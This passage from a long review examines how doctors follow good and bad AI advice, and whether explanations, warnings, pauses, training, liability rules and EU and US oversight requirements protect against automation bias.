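For an urgent decision, a clinic has some reason to show the AI's output at once if it has checked the tool on similar patients and the tool makes fewer mistakes than its doctors do. Making the doctor write down an opinion first could take time the patient doesn't have. But early on, the AI may not yet have the blood pressure or scan that would change its recommendation, so the display could summarize findings as they arrive and hold back the recommendation until the essential ones are in. If the AI suggests something dangerous, such as an extreme dose, it is probably worth taking a few seconds to check it against the usual range.

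When there is time, as with a cancer plan or a long-term prescription, separate opinions make more sense. The extra minute or so in Everett's trial is worth spending on a decision that will affect the patient for months. The doctor can write a short provisional plan while the AI works from the same record without seeing her plan, and then compare the two. For serious disagreements, Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking the doctor to write down her reasons or bringing in a second radiologist, and either would suit treatment plans too. A doctor using a chatbot on her own can get much of the benefit by describing the findings, asking an open question, and not mentioning her own diagnosis until she has read the answer.

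## Can explanations, warnings or training keep doctors from following bad advice?

Besides having doctors judge a case first, a hospital can try to protect them from bad advice by showing them the reasons for the advice, warning them when it may be wrong, making them stop and think before they accept it, or training them to use AI. A remedy that only made doctors more suspicious would lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. To show that a remedy works, researchers therefore have to give doctors both right and wrong advice and score the two separately.

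### Heat maps that showed the fault

An explanation should let a doctor see what a prediction is based on and reject it if that basis is bad. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that, for this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to let clinicians review their software's logic.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and judged whether each patient's condition was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

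Some vignettes came with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model. Others came with predictions from models that the researchers had trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80.

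Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of their assessments right. The Hospitalist gives the change from that baseline in each condition:

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought the faults in the heat maps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

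Accuracy fell further without the heat maps, so the experiment shows that this kind of explanation gave little protection, not that it made matters worse. The results are still sometimes used to argue that explanations do harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, cites the 9.1-point fall with heat maps in a passage on the "counterproductive effects of transparency itself".

Using a heat map to catch a bad prediction takes several steps. The clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the model, notice that they lie over bone, remember that pneumonia doesn't show up there, and conclude that she should ignore the prediction for this patient. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't know this could easily assume that the model has found something in the bone that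 she can't see.

### Arrows on correct advice

Explanations looked more useful in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023). They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The analysis left out two X-rays, one because it was normal and had nothing to point at, and the other because a technical fault removed its arrows.

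The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points (p = 0.042). The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, and many of them had little room to improve.

However, all the advice was correct, and the physicians answered by saying whether they agreed with it. "Accuracy" therefore meant agreement with the advice, and a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see the disease for themselves, or may just have made the advice more convincing. If an arrow pointed at the wrong place, the first effect would help physicians reject the advice, while the second would make them more likely to follow it.

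Gaube and colleagues showed physicians only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal case, and because one or two mistakes in eight X-rays might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser altogether. They say researchers still need to test explanations of wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, their earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice that came without arrows.

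### Who can check an explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) examined how people with very different amounts of knowledge respond to AI advice, including wrong advice. In the study, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students each diagnosed skin diseases from 12 photographs. On average, the AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12. Participants saw either its prediction with a confidence figure, or the same prediction with a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can also process images.

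Another 623 people with no medical background did an easier task, telling melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) from harmless moles. The AI was right on ten of their 12 images. Written explanations made these participants follow it more, whether it was right or wrong:

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence figure | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
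| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)), the explanation would have lowered overall accuracy.

Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news report from the lead researcher's department, calls expertise a "firewall". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time and so had very little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have scored zero both times and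 appeared to have resisted the advice.

The comparison with students is more informative because students and physicians did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if all their correct answers came on images where the AI was also correct. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than physicians (0.4 to 13). Even this measure partly reflects ability, since someone who ignored the AI but found the two or three images it got wrong too hard would also count as deferential. But the result agrees with the study of radiology residents, in which the senior residents recognized bad risk estimates and the junior ones often didn't.

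The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's opinion and its written explanation before giving their own first answer than when they answered first. This was the largest increase for any type of explanation, but the order made no measurable difference to physicians' final accuracy.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. They gained 8 points less with the written explanation than with the prediction alone, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27). Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the written explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08), which is useful because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can send the photograph to a dermatologist.

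### Why the reader's own knowledge matters

Bayes' rule helps explain why the same explanation can protect one reader and mislead another. An explanation is evidence about a prediction only if it would differ if the prediction were wrong. In the skin experiments, GPT-4V explained a prediction that another model had already made. When that model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole had standard signs of melanoma, such as two halves that didn't match.

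A reader who can't judge whether a mole is lopsided would find this explanation as convincing as an explanation of a correct prediction. Its likelihood ratio for her is close to 1, so it shouldn't change her mind, though it often does. A dermatologist can see that the description doesn't fit the mole, which gives her a reason to distrust the prediction, but only if she compares the two.

Even an explanation that a doctor can check may not show how the AI actually reached its prediction. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, 2022) quotes an earlier warning that explanations written after the fact are "fool's gold", because they can make users wrongly believe they understand the system.

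Two further results fit this account. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). The gain was unrelated to their experience, perhaps because even the least experienced dermatologist can check a statement about a mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence without a significant gain in accuracy, which is a bad sign.

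The other result comes from *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways for an LLM to present its advice to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors are used to such lists, but a list gives no reasoning, so a radiologist can't check it step by step against the image.

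So explanations can help specialists who read them critically, but they have a poor record as a general safeguard. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews the clinical experiments and concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Some explanations don't even change the weight, as in Nagendran and colleagues' sepsis experiment, where they had no measurable effect on doses.

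### A traffic light for each case

A warning does part of the doctor's checking by flagging cases that deserve a closer look, so she no longer has to find the flaw in the AI's reasoning.

The main test is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint that Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026. The 72 physicians in the study had all trained in using LLMs. Each worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

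Half of the experiment's design repeats the team's earlier trial of wrong advice. The new part is a nudge, a change in how information is presented that steers people without restricting their choices. Physicians in one group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, meant to set their expectations. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a green-to-red traffic light, which the researchers derived by averaging the outputs of three LLMs from different model families. The other group saw only the recommendations.

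Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which physicians had received the nudge. Physicians who received it scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The interval includes both a trivial benefit and a large one. In the earlier trial, physicians given partly flawed advice scored 14 points below those given sound advice. The nudge may therefore have made up about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

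The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked. The traffic light is the better candidate because it differed between good and bad recommendations. The benchmark figure described ChatGPT's normal performance, but the researchers had spoiled half of its answers, so the figure probably made the advice look more reliable than it was. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, warn that some remedies for over-reliance seem to make it worse in this way, by implying that an AI suits the user's task better than it does.

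### Did the nudge make doctors reject good advice?

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't settle this question. If the nudge had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, it must have raised scores on the three with flawed advice by about 15 points. If it lowered scores by 5 points on the cases with sound advice, it raised them by about 20 points on the others. It may also have helped on both, because a green light could persuade a hesitant physician to accept good advice.

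The answer matters because few hospitals would install a tool that is wrong half the time. Suppose the traffic light raises doctors' scores by 20 points when the advice is wrong and lowers them by 5 when it is right. If the advice is wrong in 10% of cases, the average effect would be (0.1 × 20) − (0.9 × 5) = −2.5 points, so a traffic light that helped in the trial would lower scores in the clinic.

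The meaning of a red light would also change. Imagine a signal that turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and, by mistake, for 10% of right ones:

| Out of 100 recommendations | AI wrong half the time | AI wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | 40 | 8 |
| Red lights on right advice | 5 | 9 |
| Share of red lights that are deserved | 89% | 47% |

In the second setting, more than half of the red lights are false alarms, and doctors may learn to ignore them. Green lights are more dependable than in the first setting, since only 2 of 83 would appear on wrong advice, compared with 10 of 55. A doctor could reasonably treat a red light as a reason to look again, but not as proof that the advice is wrong.

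### Where the signal would come from

The three LLMs in the trial had an easier task than they would in a hospital. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. A real error may come from a gap or mistake in medical writing that every developer used for training. All the models might then agree on the wrong answer, and the doctor would see a green light on it. Running several models for every question also takes time and money.

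The AI could report its own confidence instead, but that confidence may be high even when the AI is wrong. An audit of the hospital's own records could show how often the tool has been right for similar patients, and would catch faults that all the models share. A simple check of drug doses against the usual range needs no second AI. No single signal would catch every kind of error, so a hospital would probably want at least two.

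The easiest warning to give is whether the tool has been tested on patients like the one being treated. Vinas and colleagues did not give the doctors in their study this information, and it is not known whether it would have made them more careful.

### Making doctors stop and think

Designers can also interrupt the doctor before she accepts the advice, for example by requiring her to write down a reason, name another diagnosis, or say why the AI could be wrong. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

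*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such interruptions reduced over-reliance on AI significantly more than simple explanations. The participants were not clinicians. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the method may be least helpful for people most inclined to accept an answer without much thought.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier work in which users often found the most effective interruptions frustrating or cumbersome. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke propose interrupting physicians with brief questions or a checklist on the screen of a tool that estimates a patient's chance of surviving for a year after a procedure, but they did not test the idea.

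The closest tests with clinicians are the experiments in which doctors recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, since that also forces them to think first. These experiments had mixed results for accuracy. Everett and colleagues found that answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a doctor making 20 such decisions a day would spend an extra 19 minutes on them.

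Writing a reason would presumably take longer than recording an answer. *Aligning incentives* describes clinicians who already face crowded record screens and alert fatigue, seeing so many alerts that they stop responding to them. A doctor who has to justify every acceptance may soon paste in the same phrase each time. Asking for a reason only when the AI's advice would change the doctor's plan, or when the treatment is dangerous, would take less time and might keep the answers from becoming routine.

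### Courses in AI

Training is the easiest remedy to recommend, but it is also the least tested. A 20-hour course was not enough to protect the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* from bad advice. Physicians in the nudge trial were required to have at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice, and they still did better with an extra safeguard than without one. Neither trial had an untrained group, so we can't tell from them whether a course helps.

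Studies have had mixed results on whether doctors who say they know more about AI are more likely to follow its advice. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment with arrows, physicians who reported more knowledge of AI were more accurate, but all the advice was right, so this shows only that they agreed with it more often. In Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant study, clinicians who were familiar with machine learning accepted far fewer recommendations. Knowledge of AI may make doctors more trusting or more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

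It also isn't clear what a course should teach. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke point out that it is hard to give doctors guidance because researchers have established little about how they should use AI, and that it is unclear which of their own biases doctors most need to know about. Two thirds of Jabbour's participants had never heard of systematic bias. Teaching them that it exists would take a few minutes and seems worthwhile, but they would still need knowledge of X-rays to recognize it in a particular X-ray.

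There is better evidence that medical training helps doctors resist bad advice than that AI training does, but it comes from comparing junior and senior doctors, who also differ in other ways. A trial of AI training would need to assign some doctors to a course and others to none, then give both groups both right and wrong advice from a tool they might really use.

### Ranking the remedies

Case-by-case warnings have the strongest evidence of helping doctors who receive bad advice, but that evidence comes from one small randomized trial, available as a preprint. The trial used planted errors, and far more of them than a clinic should see. A hospital that wanted to use traffic-light warnings would therefore have to test them on its own tool's real mistakes.

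Required pauses come second. They have reduced over-reliance on AI in controlled experiments, but the participants weren't clinicians, and related trials in which doctors made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice don't clearly support pauses.

Explanations rank third, even though researchers have tested them on far more clinicians. In Jabbour's large trial, heat maps with faults that were meant to be obvious did little to protect clinicians from bad advice. The encouraging results come mostly from specialists judging images in their own field. A hospital therefore has good reason to offer radiologists and dermatologists explanations they can check, but little basis for relying on explanations to protect a doctor working outside her specialty.

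AI courses rank last among these remedies because the trials so far have not compared trained doctors with untrained ones. Courses could work well, but a hospital that relies on them alone is choosing the remedy with the least evidence.

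## How do liability, regulation and colleagues affect the doctor's choice?

A doctor who can tell good AI advice from bad may still have reasons to follow the bad advice, or to avoid AI altogether. If a patient is harmed, a court may ask why she overruled the software. Regulators expect her to check its output, and colleagues and patients may think less of her for consulting it. She faces these pressures whether or not the advice is right.

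### Four ways a case can end

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Whether the doctor breached that duty depends largely on whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The patient usually does well, so there is no claim | The patient may be harmed, and the patient's lawyer can point out that the AI had the right answer |
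| Wrong | The patient may be harmed. The doctor can argue that an approved tool supported her, and the lawyer can argue that she should have checked it | The patient usually does well, so there is no claim |

A doctor gets no credit in court for the patients she protected by overruling wrong advice, because those patients don't sue.

Real cases offer little guidance on the other outcomes. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, write that there are not yet enough negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Many malpractice claims also settle before trial, though the settlement depends partly on what the two sides expect a jury to decide. Researchers have therefore turned to mock jurors, who read a short invented case and judge the doctor.

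### Mock jurors and a cancer dose

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in March 2020, using a case the legal scholars had written (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). A hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg. Her physician either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her in every version.

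Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

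| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The German physicians' 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

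In 2020, a physician's rating rose by 1.22 points when the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68. A physician who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave the standard dose therefore scored slightly lower than one who accepted it.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The pattern recurred, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the earlier figure, and the difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice was no longer significant in any group. Public attitudes may have changed, or the samples may have differed, since both teams excluded many participants who failed attention or comprehension checks.

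These results are more reassuring for doctors who want to follow AI advice than for patients. As Tobia and colleagues point out, the AI was wrong when the physician accepted its advice and right when the physician rejected it. The American participants in 2020 were more forgiving of physicians who followed wrong advice than of those who rejected right advice, although the patient was harmed in both cases.

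The participants gave their ratings without hearing an expert explain what a fivefold overdose of a chemotherapy drug can do and without deliberating with other jurors, so the ratings are not equivalent to verdicts. Both teams also studied a single case.

### A radiologist who misses what the AI found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment with mock jurors in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 laypeople considered two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and one for missing a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

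In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. That fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three quarters when the AI had found it. The fall could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that an AI making the same mistake protects the doctor. The rise, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty", is much larger.

Some of this penalty is reasonable, because missing a problem seems worse when a tool has pointed it out. But jurors see only the one flag that turned out to be right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of those along with 95 healthy scans. Of its 140 flags, 68% are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses one usually has good reason to.

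When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it when they learn that it isn't.

How a radiologist uses AI also affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says that the team reused its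 earlier hypothetical case, so the 52.9% figure suggests that reading the scan twice removed most of the penalty.

The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the jurors were rewarding the radiologist's procedure. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's may therefore protect doctors legally even when it doesn't make them more accurate. Nobody yet knows whether a double reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

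### When the safer choice for the doctor is worse for the patient

Ryan and colleagues suggested that doctors worry more about liability when they decline a treatment that software recommends. The mock jurors' answers suggest that this worry is realistic, but a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that jurors would find against a doctor in 50% of harmful outcomes if she had followed the AI and in 75% if she had overruled it. Following the advice would harm 6% of patients like hers, so her risk of losing a lawsuit would be 3% (0.06 × 0.5). If overruling it would harm only 3%, doing so would lower her risk to 2.25%, and the safer choice for her patients would also be safer for her. But if overruling it would harm 5%, doing so would raise her risk to 3.75%, even though it would still be safer for her patients. She therefore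 has a legal reason to follow the AI whenever overruling it would harm between 4% and 6% of patients, although overruling it would be better for them.

Fear of liability should therefore matter most in close decisions. A doctor who is sure the AI's dose is dangerous has little to gain legally by giving it.

### The AI's output in the patient's file

A lawyer can show that a doctor contradicted the AI only if someone kept its output. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. A stored result could push a radiologist to order an extra scan she thinks unnecessary, because the scan is easier to defend than a documented disagreement with the AI.

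Researchers have tested this idea only in a small pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether the patients needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then with results that supposedly came from AI. In one session they believed the hospital would save the AI's results in the patient's file, and in another that it would delete them. The researchers had made 12 of the results wrong.

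| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded scans after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Cancers missed after a false all-clear | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping a record of the result significantly increased unneeded scans (p = 0.03). It may also have increased missed cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Most of the harm from wrong advice occurred even when the radiologists thought nobody would keep a record.

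The analysis included only five radiologists and eight false alarms, so the 5.5-point increase in unneeded scans amounts to about two decisions out of 40. None of the radiologists risked a real lawsuit, so the effect could be larger in practice. The pilot justifies a bigger trial, but a hospital can't use it to predict how much a record would change its doctors' decisions.

Deleting the results would also cause problems, because a hospital needs them to find out how often its AI is wrong, and an injured patient may need them as evidence. Keeping the AI's result together with the doctor's initial reading and her reason for disagreeing might relieve some of the pressure on her.

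### What the European Union asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

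Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. The article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. Its requirement that two people separately verify a result applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, not to medical advice.

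These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group. A general chatbot that a doctor opens on her phone may fall outside these duties altogether, because its developer doesn't sell it as a medical device.

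### What a US doctor should be able to review

US rules also rely on the doctor's judgment, but to determine which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. One condition for exclusion, as reprinted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that the software should let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

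According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its label state the intended use, the intended patients and the data required. The agency also recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, since a doctor with only seconds to act has little time to review the software's advice.

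If software fails this condition, the FDA regulates it as a device. The exemption therefore treats the doctor's review as a substitute for some of the FDA's review.

The 2026 guidance also relaxes the rules for software that offers only one option. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will not enforce its device requirements when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. Experiments give little reason to think a list of options would be safer. In the sepsis study described earlier, physicians who saw one recommendation chose well at least as often as those who saw two or three.

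### Will a reviewing doctor catch the errors?

Both sets of rules are based on the assumption that a doctor who has the right information and the power to overrule the AI will often stop its mistakes. The experiments support this assumption for gross errors in a doctor's own field, such as the extreme doses that intensive care doctors mostly rejected. But many clinicians missed plausible errors, even after AI training or with heat maps to guide them.

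The information in the rules is also too general to solve this problem. A doctor may know about automation bias and have read how the developers validated the algorithm, but still be unable to tell that a particular recommendation is wrong. If she overrules the AI and it turns out to have been right, her decision may also count against her in court.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a screen has a warning and an override button, but not that doctors use them well. A more direct test would plant errors in the tool's recommendations and count how many of these clinicians overrule, and how many correct recommendations they overrule.

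### What colleagues think of a doctor who uses AI

A doctor has reason to care what colleagues think of her using AI, because her reputation affects which patients they refer to her. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals in August and September 2024. The clinicians judged a fictional physician who was treating a patient with diabetes. The physician used no generative AI, used it as the main tool for the decision, or used it only to verify a decision.

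| Physician's use of AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Patient's healthcare experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Presenting the AI as a check recovered a little over half of the loss in perceived skill. The participants still rated AI as somewhat helpful for accurate assessments, and they rated a version customized for their institution as more helpful.

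The experiment had no version in which the physician consulted a colleague or a textbook, so it can't show how much of the penalty was specific to AI. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who sought any kind of advice looked less competent. The sample was also a small, self-selected share of the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list, and attitudes may have softened as more doctors have started using AI.

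Such a penalty could discourage doctors from using a helpful tool, or encourage them to use it without telling anyone. It could also help if it leads them to form their own opinion first and use AI as a check.

### What patients think

The public also rates doctors lower for using AI, though by a smaller margin. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated a physician who was described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or whose description didn't mention AI.

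Participants rated the physician's competence at 3.85 points when AI was not mentioned and 3.58 when the physician used AI for treatment. Their willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15, and ratings for trustworthiness and empathy fell too. Even AI for administration lowered every rating, and ratings did not differ significantly among the three uses. Participants seem to have reacted more to the mention of AI than to how it might affect their care.

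These Americans preferred a doctor who didn't mention AI, but those acting as jurors were harsher on a doctor who rejected its advice. The two views are compatible, because the jurors were judging a doctor whose hospital already used the tool and whose patient had already come to harm. Still, a doctor who wants to please both groups has an incentive to follow the AI's advice without telling her patients.

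## What has been seen in real clinics, and what happens to doctors' skills?

Most experiments described so far gave doctors a complete case, time to think and advice they had agreed to read. A doctor in a clinic gets interrupted and has to piece the case together from the patient, the record, test results and colleagues. If she is wrong, a patient may be harmed. She can also ignore the AI's advice or never open it.

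These conditions could weaken the AI's influence, because a busy doctor may not look at the advice, or strengthen it, because she may have no time to check what she reads.

### A chatbot that interviewed patients first

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two large hospitals in western China. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without a referral from a family doctor. PreA, built on a small OpenAI model, asks patients about their symptoms and history, then writes a referral report with up to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests and treatments.

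Between February and April 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients, or relatives answering for them, to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it. Each patient then saw one of 111 specialists in 24 fields. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading a PreA report. They received only the age and sex of patients who had not used PreA.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it, a reduction of 29%. Specialists rated the PreA report's help in coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the other report, but the other report gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any fuller report would be more useful. Patients who had used PreA found it easier to communicate with the specialist (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44), but they knew which group they were in. Help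 from staff made no significant difference to any of these results.

### Could anyone tell from the notes?

Tao and colleagues also checked whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions without thinking for themselves. They collected the specialists' notes on 876 patients, 576 of whom had used PreA. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on two thirds of the notes and tested whether it could identify the PreA patients from the remaining notes.

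The classifier's F1 score was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of notes labelled "PreA" that really came from PreA patients with the share of PreA notes that were correctly labelled. About 66% of the notes came from PreA patients, so tossing a coin to label each note would give shares of about 66% and 50%, and an F1 score that is also about 0.57.

This is fairly good evidence against wholesale copying. Reviewers rated the quality of the diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 in PreA's reports and 2.49 in the specialists' notes (blank notes lowered the second figure), so pasted text would probably have stood out. But the researchers made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone. A hospital that put the same report into its electronic record might see much more copying.

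Some decisions may have changed despite this result. If the reports had led specialists to choose a different drug for one patient in 20, about 29 of the 576 notes would name a different drug. Those notes would be spread across 24 specialties, so a classifier would have little chance of finding a pattern. The researchers also found no significant differences in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments, but replacing one test with another would not change those numbers. Many notes were also incomplete. Each part that reviewers compared with PreA's reports had been left blank in roughly a quarter to a third of the notes.

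The specialists' answers suggest the reports had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 called PreA useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those valued its suggested diagnoses. Their notes agreed with PreA's diagnosis in 67% of cases and rarely contradicted it. The specialists may have followed PreA, or they may have reached the same obvious answer independently. To find out, the researchers would have needed some patients to use PreA without their specialists seeing the report.

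### Red, yellow and green in Nairobi

A study at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, did run the AI for clinicians who could not see its output. Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. They have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship, so they may have more to gain from AI than doctors do.

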